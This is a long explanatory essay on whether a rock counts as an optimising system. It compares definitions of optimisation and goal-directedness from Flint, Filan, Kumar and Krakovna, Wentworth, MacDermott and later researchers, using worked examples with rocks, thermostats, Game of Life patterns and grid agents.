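A one-kilogram rock that rolls down a slope one metre high turns about 10 joules into heat and, at room temperature, increases entropy by roughly 3.5 × 10²¹ bits. A rock that cools from 30 °C to 20 °C in a large room increases entropy by about 5 × 10²² bits. If all microscopic arrangements count, the bottom of the valley is no smaller a target than air temperature, because almost every arrangement of the rock, valley and air has the rock at the bottom. If only positions and temperatures count, both targets are small, and both rocks qualify.

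Counting every arrangement would also exclude the thermostat, since burning gas increases entropy too. It is therefore more useful to count only the variables the observer cares about, and accept the cooling rock as a weak case. Dovetail similarly tends to accept that attractors (the standard mathematical name for what Flint calls target sets) count as optimisation, but considers agents the more interesting class.

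The review of Flint's essay treats this breadth as a drawback for anyone studying risks from AI. By Flint's definition, bacteria optimise for infection and runaway global warming optimises for higher temperatures, but these dangers need very different remedies. The reviewer proposes that agency is optimisation plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer towards its goal in a class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. A rock in a valley would fail this requirement, and so would an ordinary thermostat, which applies the same rule in every house.

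### How small a target has to be

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, but doesn't say how small. One commenter asked whether a system would still qualify if its target contained only one state fewer than the whole space. The strip of ground has such a target, "anywhere except position 19". A rock that starts at 19 rolls to 20, so all 20 starting positions lead to a set of 19. This narrows the possibilities by only 0.07 bits, compared with 4 bits for position 8.

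The commenter suggested measuring optimising power by the ratio of the two sizes. This avoids a sharp cut-off, but the observer still has to decide how to count the states. Dividing position 8 into ten smaller positions and leaving the others alone would make the same target look ten times larger.

Some goals have no target set. In Flint's own example, a person is trying to make money, and a higher bank balance is always better. The review suggests that a utility function suits such cases better than a division into good and bad states.

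### Reaching the same goal from many starting points

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky gives the chess computer Deep Blue as another example of a system whose final result is easier to predict than its individual steps. Predicting where billiard balls will stop, by contrast, normally requires following every collision. In the comments, Yudkowsky also mentioned finding new paths to the same goals. People who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes want the same thing candle makers did, but get it in a way the candle makers never imagined.

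Readers turned this into a more explicit condition in *[SEQ RERUN] Aiming at the Target*, a later LessWrong discussion of another of Yudkowsky's posts. One wanted a definition that included human minds and Deep Blue but excluded a rock on the ground and water running downhill. Another suggested watching a process act on many different systems. After one observation, the process could be optimising for any goal that is better met in the final state than in the initial one. Each further observation rules out some of these goals. If a narrow goal survives across a wide range of systems, and lets us predict what will happen in a new one, we have good reason to say that the process optimises for it.

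Suppose the observer of the rock in the valley considers every possible ranking of the 16 positions, without ties. Seeing the rock roll from 12 to 8 rules out the half that rank 12 above 8. After watching it start from each of the other positions, the observer is left with only the 1/16 of rankings that put 8 first. On flat ground the rock never leaves its starting position, so even 16 trials rule out nothing.

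The first reader objected that an observer can still copy the target from the results. Even requiring the process to hit many different targets seemed easy to cheat, because someone could divide one target into many smaller ones. The other reader replied that this doesn't create a wide range of targets, just as buying one company's shares a dollar at a time doesn't create a diverse portfolio.

That answers the complaint about dividing targets, but not the one about choosing them afterwards. The disturbance test has an advantage here because the observer can write down "position 8" before pushing the rock again. That prediction would fail on flat ground but succeeds in the valley, which is why the second reader was willing to call gravity a weak optimisation process.

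Another participant suggested a harder test, checking whether water avoids small hollows to reach the lowest possible place. Neither water nor the rock does this. If the valley had a small dip at position 12, a rock coming from position 16 would settle there and never reach 8.

### Bottle caps

Flint's definition excludes the cap in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* for two related reasons. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin. If somebody moves a water molecule outside the bottle, nothing tends to bring it back.

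A commenter on Filan's post compared an ordinary bottle cap with a superintelligent one that has manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on its bottle. Both caps behave the same way when left alone, but the superintelligent cap would stay on in a far wider range of circumstances if somebody tried to remove it. Similarly, a machine that looked like the rock by the door and had the goal of staying there would be indistinguishable from the rock until someone moved them both and the machine tried to return.

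Filan wanted a definition based on internal workings, so that people could tell whether an algorithm optimises without running it. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves a score, seems to Filan to be an optimisation algorithm because one can see that each step brings an improvement. In a later review of the post, Filan knew of no definition that met this requirement. The disturbance test doesn't meet it either, since the observer has to run the system and interfere with it. Doing so could be dangerous with a powerful AI system, though it matters little for a rock.

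### Blocks and eaters in the Game of Life

In the Game of Life, an observer can change one cell and calculate exactly what follows, whereas disturbing a real object leaves some doubt about what else has changed. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Kumar and Krakovna, 2021) uses the game to define robustness and basins of attraction. A pattern's context is everything around it on the board. The pattern is robust for a property within a set of contexts if the board eventually has that property in every one of them. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this holds.

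Their equivalent of the bottle cap is the block, a two-by-two square of live cells that stays the same for ever if nothing touches it. They say it is not an optimising system, because it produces nothing more specific than its own existence and is easy to disturb. Their equivalent of the ball in a valley is a pattern called the eater. When a glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally across the board, reaches the eater on a suitable path, the eater destroys it and regains its own shape. Boards that start with different gliders therefore end up the same, with only the eater left.

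The rules make it possible to check how the block responds to every one of the smallest disturbances, though the study does not do this. If someone switches off one of the block's four cells, the other three each have two live neighbours and survive. The empty corner has three live neighbours, so it comes back on and the block is whole again after one step, whereas a chipped rock stays chipped.

The block is less robust to added cells. Twelve cells surround it. Switching on any of the eight that share an edge with it destroys the whole pattern in four steps. Switching on one of the four at the corners turns it into a different stable pattern with five cells, called a boat.

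| One-cell change | Number of such changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a cell of the block | 4 | The block returns after one step |
| Add a cell that shares an edge with it | 8 | The board is empty after four steps |
| Add a cell at a corner | 4 | A boat, which is permanent |

The block therefore recovers from 4 of these 16 changes. It would be a very weak optimising system under a literal reading of Flint's definition, because the whole block and the four damaged versions all lead to the same target. Kumar and Krakovna's "no" reasonably describes how fragile the block is, but it depends on which disturbances the observer includes.

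Kumar and Krakovna ran into a related problem. They originally counted an empty board as an optimising system, because a few stray cells on it soon die and leave it empty again. They then realised that the empty space around any finite pattern does the same, so every finite pattern would qualify. Their formal definition also allows trivial properties. For example, an observer can list every board on which a pattern might start and call that list the property, which the pattern then achieves immediately in every context. This is much like a copied goal, and it is uninteresting because the target is as large as the set of starting boards. They say that a system looks more like an optimiser as its contexts become more varied and its target more restrictive, but they leave open how to measure either one.

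### Which part of the system does the optimising

Flint's definition applies to a whole system, such as a rock and a valley or a house and its heating. A system can meet it without containing an optimiser, meaning a part that does the optimising. Some systems divide fairly clearly into an engine that optimises and an object that is optimised, such as a robot and the vase it moves. A tree does not divide in this way, because no part of it does the growing while another part is grown.

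Flint uses this to answer Filan's question about the liver. A person who earns money is part of an optimising system, and the liver is necessary for that system to work, but asking whether the liver is the optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Flint therefore doesn't have to say that a liver optimises a bank balance. But this answer doesn't directly settle the original question of whether the rock is an optimiser, because that question is also about a part.

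Dovetail's page *Optimizer* proposes a way to tell when such questions do have answers. If two states of a system differ only in one region, and one leads to optimisation while the other doesn't, this is good evidence that the optimisation is due to that region, and it makes sense to call the region an optimiser. The thermostat passes this test because cutting a wire inside it stops the room from returning to 20 °C, whereas removing an armchair makes no difference.

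Many other regions also pass this test, so being necessary for a result isn't enough to make something an optimiser. Blocking the gas pipe also stops the room from recovering, and damaging the liver stops the person from earning. In the valley, levelling the ground stops the rock from returning to position 8, which would make the valley an optimiser. Replacing the rock with a brick, which doesn't roll, has the same effect, so the rock would count as an optimiser of its own position.

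Dovetail itself doubts that the test is sufficient. It mentions systems that keep optimising when any one part is changed but stop when several parts are changed together. The thermostat with a spare is an example, because the observer would have to disable both thermostats. Altair's draft *The optimization toolbox* describes the same kind of search in the Game of Life, where the observer changes groups of cells to find which ones stop the optimisation. Altair warns that such a change might create something like an asteroid, a new pattern that flies in and destroys the optimiser. The cells where the asteroid started would not have been part of the optimiser, even though changing them stopped it.

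Flint's notion of retargetability separates the thermostat from the rock more clearly. A system is retargetable if a tiny change can give it a different target that it reaches just as well. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot take the vase somewhere else, and turning a thermostat's dial makes it hold the room at 17 °C. No comparably small change would make the rock roll to position 5 instead of 8, because somebody would have to reshape the valley.

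But retargetability may conflict with robustness. Kumar and Krakovna suggest that if a system is easy to retarget, its surroundings might also retarget it by accident. A child playing with the thermostat dial can leave the house at 17 °C all night, whereas brushing against the rock can't make it settle halfway up the valley.

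## Checking whether the target lies outside the system

A round rock in a valley returns to the bottom after a push, so under the disturbance test it can count as a weak optimiser of its own position. The rock's own position does not qualify as a target under Wentworth's criterion, optimisation at a distance, because it is not far from the rock.

### What counts as far away

In Wentworth's causal graph, two variables are far apart when one can influence the other only through many intermediate layers. The thermostat's signal starts the boiler, the boiler heats the water, the water heats the radiator, the radiator heats the air beside it, and that air mixes with the rest of the room. The temperature by the far wall is therefore five steps from the signal. The rock's pressure on the floor is itself one of the rock's actions, so there are no steps between them.

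The distance can also be in time. Wentworth's example is someone planning a party, who makes decisions long before the party happens. The layers in between might be snapshots of the whole world at successive moments.

aysja objected that bacteria seem like agents even though the chemicals they follow are right next to them. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Each decision depends only on the sugar at the cell's surface, but bacteria all over a tray soon converge on a sugar cube. Where a bacterium ends up is many swims and tumbles away from its first decision, so it arguably meets the criterion.

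Distance in this sense has no unit. Wentworth said on AXRP that he thinks of the layers as nested Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of connections through which everything inside must act on everything outside. Filan pointed out, and Wentworth agreed, that the blankets can be packed tightly or loosely, which makes it hard to say whether something is three units away or ten. For example, an observer could divide a floorboard into a hundred thin slices and claim that the rock affects the underside from a hundred layers away.

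Wentworth also told AXRP that he mostly doesn't care about something that optimises only a one-centimetre cube around itself, unless it affects things further away. His not caring about such a system doesn't show that it fails to optimise. For example, a tiny heater that holds a quartz crystal at a steady temperature works on the same principle as a wall thermostat.

### The Telephone Theorem

Distance is useful because of a result that Wentworth calls the Telephone Theorem, after the game in which people whisper a message down a line. Each layer can only lose information about the original message, and the amount left can't fall below zero, so it must settle towards some level. Once it is close to that level, each further layer loses almost nothing. Over a long enough distance, information therefore either survives almost perfectly or disappears.

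The theorem also shows that information can last only if it is carried by a quantity that each layer passes to the next exactly, or with an error that shrinks towards zero over successive layers. In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon erase any trace of where each molecule started, but the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. These three quantities are enough for long-range predictions about the gas.

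Copying can preserve information even when each copy is unreliable. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, with a small random error each time. They then throw the first piece away and repeat this with every new piece. After many rounds, any one string may be far from the original length, but the average length of all the strings is still about as accurate as a single direct copy.

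One commenter found the mathematics almost tautological, since it amounts to little more than the claim that a quantity which can't keep falling must settle down. The theorem doesn't determine how much information survives or how quickly the rest disappears. Another commenter objected that lost information can return, because someone who mishears a message can ask the speaker to repeat it. That seems compatible with the theorem, as a complete layer would have to include the speaker's memory.

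### New actions and a looser boundary

Wentworth uses the theorem to redefine actions. Almost no details of the collisions between skin and air molecules affect anything far away, so he proposes that a system's actions are the small summary of its influence that does reach distant things. Its observations are the corresponding summary of what reaches it from far away.

This makes the exact boundary less important. The far side of the room receives the same information about when the heating was on, whether an observer draws the thermostat's boundary around the switch alone or includes the boiler. Wentworth accepts that moving the boundary to an entirely different part of the world may change which agent the observer is describing.

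For the rock, the summary depends on the direction. Its weight passes down through the floor, its heat spreads into the air, and the light it reflects may leave through the window. Filan raised this problem with Wentworth on AXRP by imagining a house with two antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the residents' heart rates. Wentworth answered that different sequences of blankets can give different summaries.

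Small interactions can also have large effects, as a commenter illustrated with viruses. Wentworth agreed that physical size is an imperfect guide to which interactions matter. Another commenter worried that defining observations by the summary assumes that the agent already divides the world into the right concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) addresses a related question about two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but may explain them with different hidden variables. It gives conditions under which one agent's variables are guaranteed to be a function of the other's. Such a guarantee would help two observers agree on a summary, but would not show that a system is steering it toward a target.

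### Every distant goal is also a nearby goal

When the researcher Adam Shimi suggested that distance might matter, Wentworth first objected that it would make no difference. Dynamic programming, a method for working backwards from a final outcome to the best earlier choices, can turn any goal about a distant variable X into a goal about the actions A:

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

Here do(A) means that someone sets the action from outside, and E is the average over what might follow. Suppose the room is at 18 °C and the utility function is −|T − 20|, where T is the temperature in an hour. If the thermostat switches the boiler on, the room reaches 20 °C nine times out of ten. The other time, the boiler fails to light and the room cools to 17 °C, as it would with the boiler off. The value of "on" is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3, and the value of "off" is −3. These values are a function of the thermostat's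 own switch, so a thermostat that optimises the room's temperature also optimises that function.

Wentworth replies that the conversion doesn't always work in reverse. Suppose a controller has three switches, but only the first is connected to the boiler. The switches have eight possible combinations, and an observer can write a copied goal that singles out any one of them. A goal about the room's temperature can't do this, because it gives the same value to all four combinations in which the first switch is on. Shimi remembered a similar intuition, that there are more ways to optimise something nearby than a specific thing far away.

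The rock in the living room presumably has no practical effect on the temperature of a house across the street. Any goal about that house gives the same value to everything the rock might do, so such a goal can't explain why the rock does one thing rather than another.

Wentworth acknowledges that his post does not prove that the criterion is non-trivial, that is, that some systems optimise at a distance and others do not. The example of the house across the street suggests that the criterion can exclude some pairs of systems and targets. But an observer can also pick a distant effect of the rock and call it the rock's goal. The rock's weight passes through the floorboards, joists and walls to the soil under the house, with very little of the force lost on the way. The observer can then say that the rock's goal is for the soil to bear an extra 10 newtons. That target is outside the rock and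 many layers away, and the rock always meets it.

### Bits of optimisation fall with distance

In a later post, Wentworth measured the bits of optimisation a system applies by Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference distribution. He proved that they can never increase from one layer to the next.

Call the system's actions M₀ and the layers beyond them M₁, M₂ and so on. Let D(Mᵢ) be the divergence at layer i. The proof assumes that only the system differs between the actual and reference cases, so each layer responds to the previous one in the same way in both. A standard rule then allows us to split the divergence of two neighbouring layers in two ways:

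D(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ) + D(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ)

D(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ₊₁) + D(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁)

The last term in the first line is zero, because the next layer responds in the same way in both cases. The last term in the second line can't be negative. D(Mᵢ) is therefore at least as large as D(Mᵢ₊₁).

Suppose a system has one switch and always sets it to "on", while in the reference case a fair coin sets it. Each layer passes along the setting but reverses it 10% of the time.

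| Layers from the switch | Probability of "on" | Bits of optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.008 |

A system can compensate by acting in many places at once. Wentworth compares this to a phased array, in which many small antennas send waves that add up to one strong signal. If the system sets three switches to "on", each with its own chain, and the target is the majority setting after three layers, the probability of "on" rises from 0.756 to 0.85. The target then receives 0.39 bits instead of 0.20, but the system has to control 3 bits at the switches.

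The system can also correct errors along the way. If it could read the setting after every layer and restore it to "on", 0.53 bits would reach the end of a chain of any length. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the last correction is only one layer from the target. A thermostat works roughly like this, repeatedly measuring the room and responding to the result. A commenter noted that Wentworth's picture of an antenna leaves out such loops between agent and environment, and Wentworth agreed that a proper model should include them.

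A reader pointed out that the result is an information-theoretic version of the second law of thermodynamics and already appears in a standard textbook. The reader took the lesson to be that rooms do not stay tidy. The reader also noted that some arrows in Wentworth's diagram run from later layers back to earlier ones, which may violate the proof's assumptions.

The theorem limits how precisely a system can choose an outcome, but the outcome can still be enormous. One commenter imagined sending a server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then transforms the world. Wentworth agreed that this would take few bits, but replied that the sender would need more to also choose what the superintelligence aimed for. Similarly, a system that controls one switch can make any outcome at most twice as likely as it would be if a fair coin set the switch.

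The theorem gives an upper bound on the optimisation that reaches a distant target. That bound would hold even if none reached it, so none of this proves that the criterion is non-trivial.

### The rock wired to a human

aysja's case of a human who presses buttons according to a rock's internal state is a hard test for this criterion, because the rock now affects things a long way off. Suppose the human reads the rock's temperature, has a garden wall built if the rock is warm, and has a pond dug if it is cold. The wall is outside the rock and many causal steps away.

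Measured in bits, the rock accounts for little of this. In the reference case, the rock is equally likely to be warm or cold, so the probability of a wall is 0.5. If the rock is warm, that probability rises to 1. This is a gain of 1 bit, and by the theorem the rock can't contribute more than that to anything else it influences. If the rock stays warm but the human is removed, and the chance of a wall appearing anyway is one in a million, then the human accounts for about 20 bits.

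These invented figures divide the credit sensibly, but they don't show where to draw the boundary. aysja thought it would be odd to draw it around the pair when the human is clearly the optimiser, but also wrong to draw it around either one alone, since each relies on the other. Wentworth left the question open and presented distance as a necessary but not sufficient condition, so a warm rock with a human attached can meet that condition without being an optimiser.

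### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Maximum entropy goal-directedness is MacDermott and colleagues' measure of how well a utility function predicts a system's decisions. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The utility function is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, an observer finds the most random behaviour that achieves it. Here, each of these behaviours means heading for the cheese with a fixed probability. The observer then picks the probability that best predicts the real mouse's behaviour and compares the resulting predictions with those of a coin toss.

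For a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is 80%. The score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats.

A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, while one that chooses at random scores 0. Because the measure allows for imperfect mice, it partly answers Shimi's complaint about Wentworth's post. Shimi thought the real problem was recognising agents that look aimless because they are incompetent, rather than telling a rock from a human.

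A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases, but leave it unsigned for simplicity.

They also prove that a system scores 0 for any target it can't affect. But if the observer may use any utility function, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions. This is the copied goal again, and they avoid it by letting the observer choose target variables that exclude the actions.

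They also prove that moving the target further away can't raise the score, provided that the decisions affect the later target only through the earlier one. So something directed at a result next week must be at least as directed at some state of affairs tomorrow. The proof turns the distant utility function into a nearby one by averaging over what follows, much as Wentworth does in his dynamic programming objection.

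However, the score does not fall gradually with distance. Suppose a switch affects a lamp through three layers that each reverse the setting 10% of the time. A system that always chooses "on" applies only 0.20 bits to the lamp, but its score for the goal of having the lamp on is still the full 0.69. This is because "on" remains its best choice however small the advantage, and the measure ignores the scale of the utilities.

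The difficulty of the goal matters more. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. They scored the best policy for goals of different sizes. The policy scored 37.8 with one goal square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 with two, three and four. The scores were lower for larger goals because many other policies also do well when the goal is easy. But when the algorithm could choose the utility function, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described it better. By the same logic, a rock's staying somewhere on Earth would be poor evidence that it has a goal, but an observer free to choose the goal could pick "stay in this exact spot" instead.

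### The rock's score

MacDermott and colleagues do not score a rock. The following figures apply their definition to one that always stays where it is.

| Options the observer gives the rock | Target | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Anything | 0 |
| Stay or move | The rock's own position | 0.69 |
| Stay, or move in one of nine directions | The rock's own position | 2.30 |
| Stay or move | A distant door that the rock can't affect | 0 |
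| Stay or move | A door that the rock props open | 0.69 |

With only one option, there is nothing to predict, so the score must be 0. If the observer adds "move" as a second option and assumes the rock's goal is to be where it is, staying becomes the only best choice, and the score rises to the maximum for two options. Replacing "move" with nine imaginary directions of movement raises the score further, to ln 10, even though the rock's behaviour is the same in every case.

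Excluding actions from the target doesn't prevent this, because the rock's position repeats its action. Requiring a target outside the rock removes the second and third rows, but not the last one. A rock that props open a door affects something outside itself, and assuming the rock wants to keep the door open predicts its behaviour perfectly.

A tiny effect is also enough to change the zero score for the distant door. Suppose moving the rock would alter the draughts in the house and lower the chance that the distant door is open from 50% by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. Staying is then the single best choice if the goal is an open door, so the score jumps from 0 to 0.69. Measured as a divergence, the rock's effect on the door is only about three billionths of a billionth of a bit. It would make sense to require both a good prediction and a noticeable effect.

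The rock and the thermostat are easier to tell apart when the target calls for different actions on different days. Suppose the residents want the door open on warm days and shut on cold ones, warm and cold days are equally common, and the door shuts whenever the rock isn't there. A rock left by the door meets this target half the time and scores 0. Someone who puts the rock by the door on warm days and removes it on cold ones scores 0.69. So does a thermostat that keeps the room comfortable by turning the boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

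This still doesn't settle the case of the rock wired to a human. Suppose the human turns on a fan whenever the rock is warm, and the rock is warm whenever the room is. If the observer treats "warm" and "cold" as the rock's options, its temperature scores 0.69 for keeping the room comfortable. The rock works like the metal strip that bends with temperature in some thermostats, and its high score comes from how the human is wired to respond to it.

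Rajcic and Søgaard offer two other awkward cases. In the first, there is no cheese in the grid, so every way of moving is equally good. The measure gives 0 to all behaviour in that grid, but they point out that this makes the mouse technically as directed at the cheese as it could be. In the second, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

The rock in the valley resembles the second case. Suppose its options are to start rolling from the left or from the right. If only its final position counts, it scores 0, because both options lead to the bottom. If the target includes the route, a rock that always starts on the left can score 0.69. Reaching the bottom from both sides counts in the rock's favour under the disturbance test, but under this measure it is the reason for the score of 0.

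The choice of variables therefore affects the score as much as anything the rock does. Abel and colleagues argue more generally that whether something in a causal model counts as the source of its actions depends on which variables the model contains. MacDermott and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own measure and treat a score as evidence from a particular set of variables. They also show that, for targets that exclude a system's own actions, some systems score above 0 and others score 0. That comes close to the non-triviality Wentworth left unproved, but the doorstop and the draught show that the measure doesn't reliably exclude rocks.

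### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Some later measures separate how goal-directed a system is from how capable it is. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance on a task with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means no better than random choice, and a negative score means worse than random. An agent that measures blocks badly won't build the tallest tower, but it can still be highly goal-directed if it makes full use of the abilities it has. A rock can only stay put, so its actual performance, its best possible performance and its performance under random choice are all the same, and it can't be given a score on this scale.

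Distance from the goal also affects how well agents pursue it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures how often language model agents take an optimal step towards a goal in a grid. Accuracy falls roughly linearly as the distance grows to 20 steps, and the estimates are noisier beyond that. This distance is measured in moves rather than Wentworth's causal layers, but the result suggests that an observer who watches an agent only when it is far from its target may underrate the agent.

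LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, measure influence across the boundary directly. They use a row of cells that are either on or off, and treat ten of them as the system and the other 200 as its environment. They then flip one cell at a time to see which others change. X is the average effect of the system on the environment, Y is the effect in the other direction, and S is how much of a change the system retains. The combined score is S(X + Y).

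Under the rule most like a rock, every cell keeps its state. The system retains every change but passes nothing out and takes nothing in, so it scores 0. A rule that only shifts the pattern along also scores 0, because the system doesn't retain anything. A real rock would probably score above 0, since it exchanges heat with the room and retains some of it for a while.

LuValle and colleagues do not treat a high score as proof of agency. They describe two controllers whose task is to match their output to a random signal. Both have error rates of 10% in the sensor, 5% in the memory and 10% in the output. One matches the signal 78.8% of the time, while the other reverses its action and matches it only 21.2% of the time. Both score 0.76 because the same amount of information passes through each part of both controllers. To tell them apart, an observer has to know what the controllers are supposed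 to achieve.

Some information is provably necessary. If a controller has to respond to an unpredictable signal, and the signal can affect the result only through the controller, at least 1 − h(ε) bits must pass through each stage. Here ε is the error rate and h(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with that probability. For the better controller, this minimum is about 0.25 bits. A rock that stays by the door whatever the weather passes on no information about the weather, so it can't do better than chance at matching the door to the weather.

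In this work, the observer still chooses the boundary. For one pair of rules, widening the system from 6 cells to 20 changed the balance of influence from mostly inward to slightly outward. LuValle and colleagues caution that widening the system also changes how many cells follow each rule, so the boundary is not the only difference. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents an algorithm designed to find boundaries. It divides systems sensibly but does not predict their behaviour reliably, partly because it assumes simple linear dynamics and treats everything else as noise.

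*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* classifies systems by how they transform their inputs, which avoids the question of where the target lies. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but follow a fixed rule, and Class III systems change their own rule as a result of what they have done. Only Class III systems can be agents. The paper objects to frame-dependence because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system.

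The rock's class still depends on which of its inputs the observer considers. It adds 10 newtons to whatever load it carries, which is Class I behaviour. But its temperature follows the room's with a delay, much like the output of an electrical filter that smooths out rapid changes, which the paper puts in Class II. The paper lists on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. Neither the rock nor an ordinary thermostat reaches Class III, so this condition excludes both.

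## Telling self-maintenance from mere persistence

Requiring a target outside the system seems to exclude bacteria and people, since both seem to optimise their own states. Wentworth replies that their target is their own future state, which is far from their present decisions. For example, putting on a coat at eight o'clock affects the wearer's temperature at noon only through many intermediate steps.

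The commenter Martín Soto asked Wentworth about an agent that cares only about things very close to it. Soto suspected that such an agent would almost always have to control distant things to get what it wants, much as someone who only wants to be warm may have to order heating oil from abroad. Wentworth gave much the same answer as on AXRP, that he probably doesn't care about an agent to which distant things don't matter even as a means.

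### The rock's future is just as far away

The answer about future states also fails to rule out the rock. If the causal layers are snapshots of the world at one-minute intervals, the rock's condition a year from now is 525,600 layers away, and so is the gardener's. The Telephone Theorem even strengthens the case for the rock, because the shape of a piece of granite is the kind of quantity that stays almost unchanged from layer to layer.

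ryan_b's suggestion that the rock optimises for remaining a rock fits this picture well. But the von Neumann story behind it, in which stable atoms do very well by evolution's standard, changes what that standard measures. A plant has many descendants largely because of what it does, such as growing leaves and making seeds. A rock can carry its information into the future just by being hard to break.

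Hardness can produce something that looks like natural selection. Suppose a beach has 1,000 granite pebbles and 1,000 chalk ones, and each year the sea destroys 1% of the granite and half of the chalk. After ten years, about 904 granite pebbles and one chalk pebble remain. The beach has moved into a small set of states in which nearly every pebble is hard, even though the granite pebbles did nothing different from the chalk ones.

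### What the argument against the rock has to add

Anyone who wants to count the bacterium and exclude the rock needs an argument along these lines:

1. The bacterium's future existence is a distant target, and so is the rock's.
2. Both are likely to hit that target, the bacterium over the next hour and the rock over the next year.
3. A system optimises for its own existence only if it has some further property P.
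4. The bacterium has P and the rock does not.
5. Therefore, the bacterium optimises for its own existence and the rock does not.

The hard part is finding P. Repair is an obvious candidate, since a cell replaces its damaged parts and a rock does not. By this test, the machine in a sealed box that only repairs its own circuits also counts as maintaining itself, which is sensible because it works to stay in existence.

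But some lifeless objects also restore themselves. A crystal with a broken corner can grow it back in a supersaturated solution of the same substance, and the block in the Game of Life replaces any one missing cell. And an animal that could not heal might still survive for years by avoiding danger. So repair is good evidence of self-maintenance, but P must be something else.

The chemistry inside a bacterium changes as it swims through sugar, but the rock's temperature also changes with the weather. So if P is having internal states that vary with the surroundings, the rock has P too, unless the two kinds of variation differ. To see whether they do, we need a more exact account of what we can infer about a system's environment from its internal states.

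### Beliefs for a doorstop, a detective and a rock

Virgo and colleagues provide such an account in their good regulator theorem. Let X be the set of the system's possible states, and Y the set of its environment's possible states. At each step, the system acts according to its state, the environment changes and returns a sensor value, and the system changes its state in response.

The observer then chooses a good set G of pairs (x, y). For a thermostat, G contains every pair in which the room's temperature is acceptable, whatever the thermostat's state. If the system is an animal regulating its own body, G instead contains every pair in which the body's state is acceptable, whatever the state of the environment. The theorem therefore covers self-regulation and regulation of the outside world in the same way.

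A regulating set R is a non-empty set of pairs inside G that the system and its environment never leave once they are in it. If such a set exists, the system is a good regulator, and the observer can attribute beliefs to it with the map

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}

A system in state x therefore "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. Similarly, the states that G pairs with x are the environments in which the system's goal is met, φ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ G}.

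By the theorem, a system is a good regulator with regulating set R exactly when three conditions hold. First, its beliefs must update consistently as sensor values arrive, which means an update may forget information but may not rule out a state that is still possible. Second, at least one state must have a non-empty set of beliefs. Third, ψ(x) must always lie inside φ(x), so that the system always "believes" its goal is met. The proof is short because never leaving R is the same condition as updating consistently.

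A doorstop satisfies all this. Virgo and colleagues model it with a single state (existing), one possible action and one possible sensor value. They always assign it the same belief, that the world is somewhere in R, which implies that the world will be in R at the next step too. R may be a very complicated set, but because the belief never changes, they call the model trivial and doubt that it is worth taking seriously.

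Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, who searches for clues and eliminates possibilities. If there are eight suspects and each clue halves the list, three clues leave the detective with one. The detective's internal state has to change with each clue, and it affects which clue the detective looks for next. They call such a system highly intertwined with its environment, but they leave a precise definition of triviality for later.

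The same method can compare a rock with a very simple creature. Suppose both are on a terrace where a parasol shades either the left half or the right half. A gardener moves the parasol on a timetable that neither the rock nor the creature can affect. The creature dries out in the sun. It has two states, "left" and "right", for the half it is sitting in. Whenever the parasol moves, the creature senses which half is now in shade and switches to that state. The rock has one state, "here", and its only goal is to exist.

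| | Rock | Creature |
|---|---|---|
| Good set | Every position of the parasol | The parasol is over the creature |
| Beliefs | "Here": the parasol is on the left or the right | "Left": the parasol is on the left. "Right": it is on the right |
| What the state reveals about the parasol, if both positions are equally likely | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The rock's model is as trivial as the doorstop's. If the observer gave the rock the creature's goal of staying in the shade, the rock would not be a good regulator. The parasol keeps moving, so the rock would leave the good set from any starting point, and no regulating set would exist.

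However, this result follows from giving the rock only one state. A real rock can be at many temperatures and can break. If the model includes those states, the rock's beliefs depend on which regulating set R the observer picks. If the air changes slowly, R could contain only pairs in which the rock is whole and about as warm as the air. A rock at 20 °C would then "believe" that the air is near 20 °C, and this belief would change as the air warmed or cooled.

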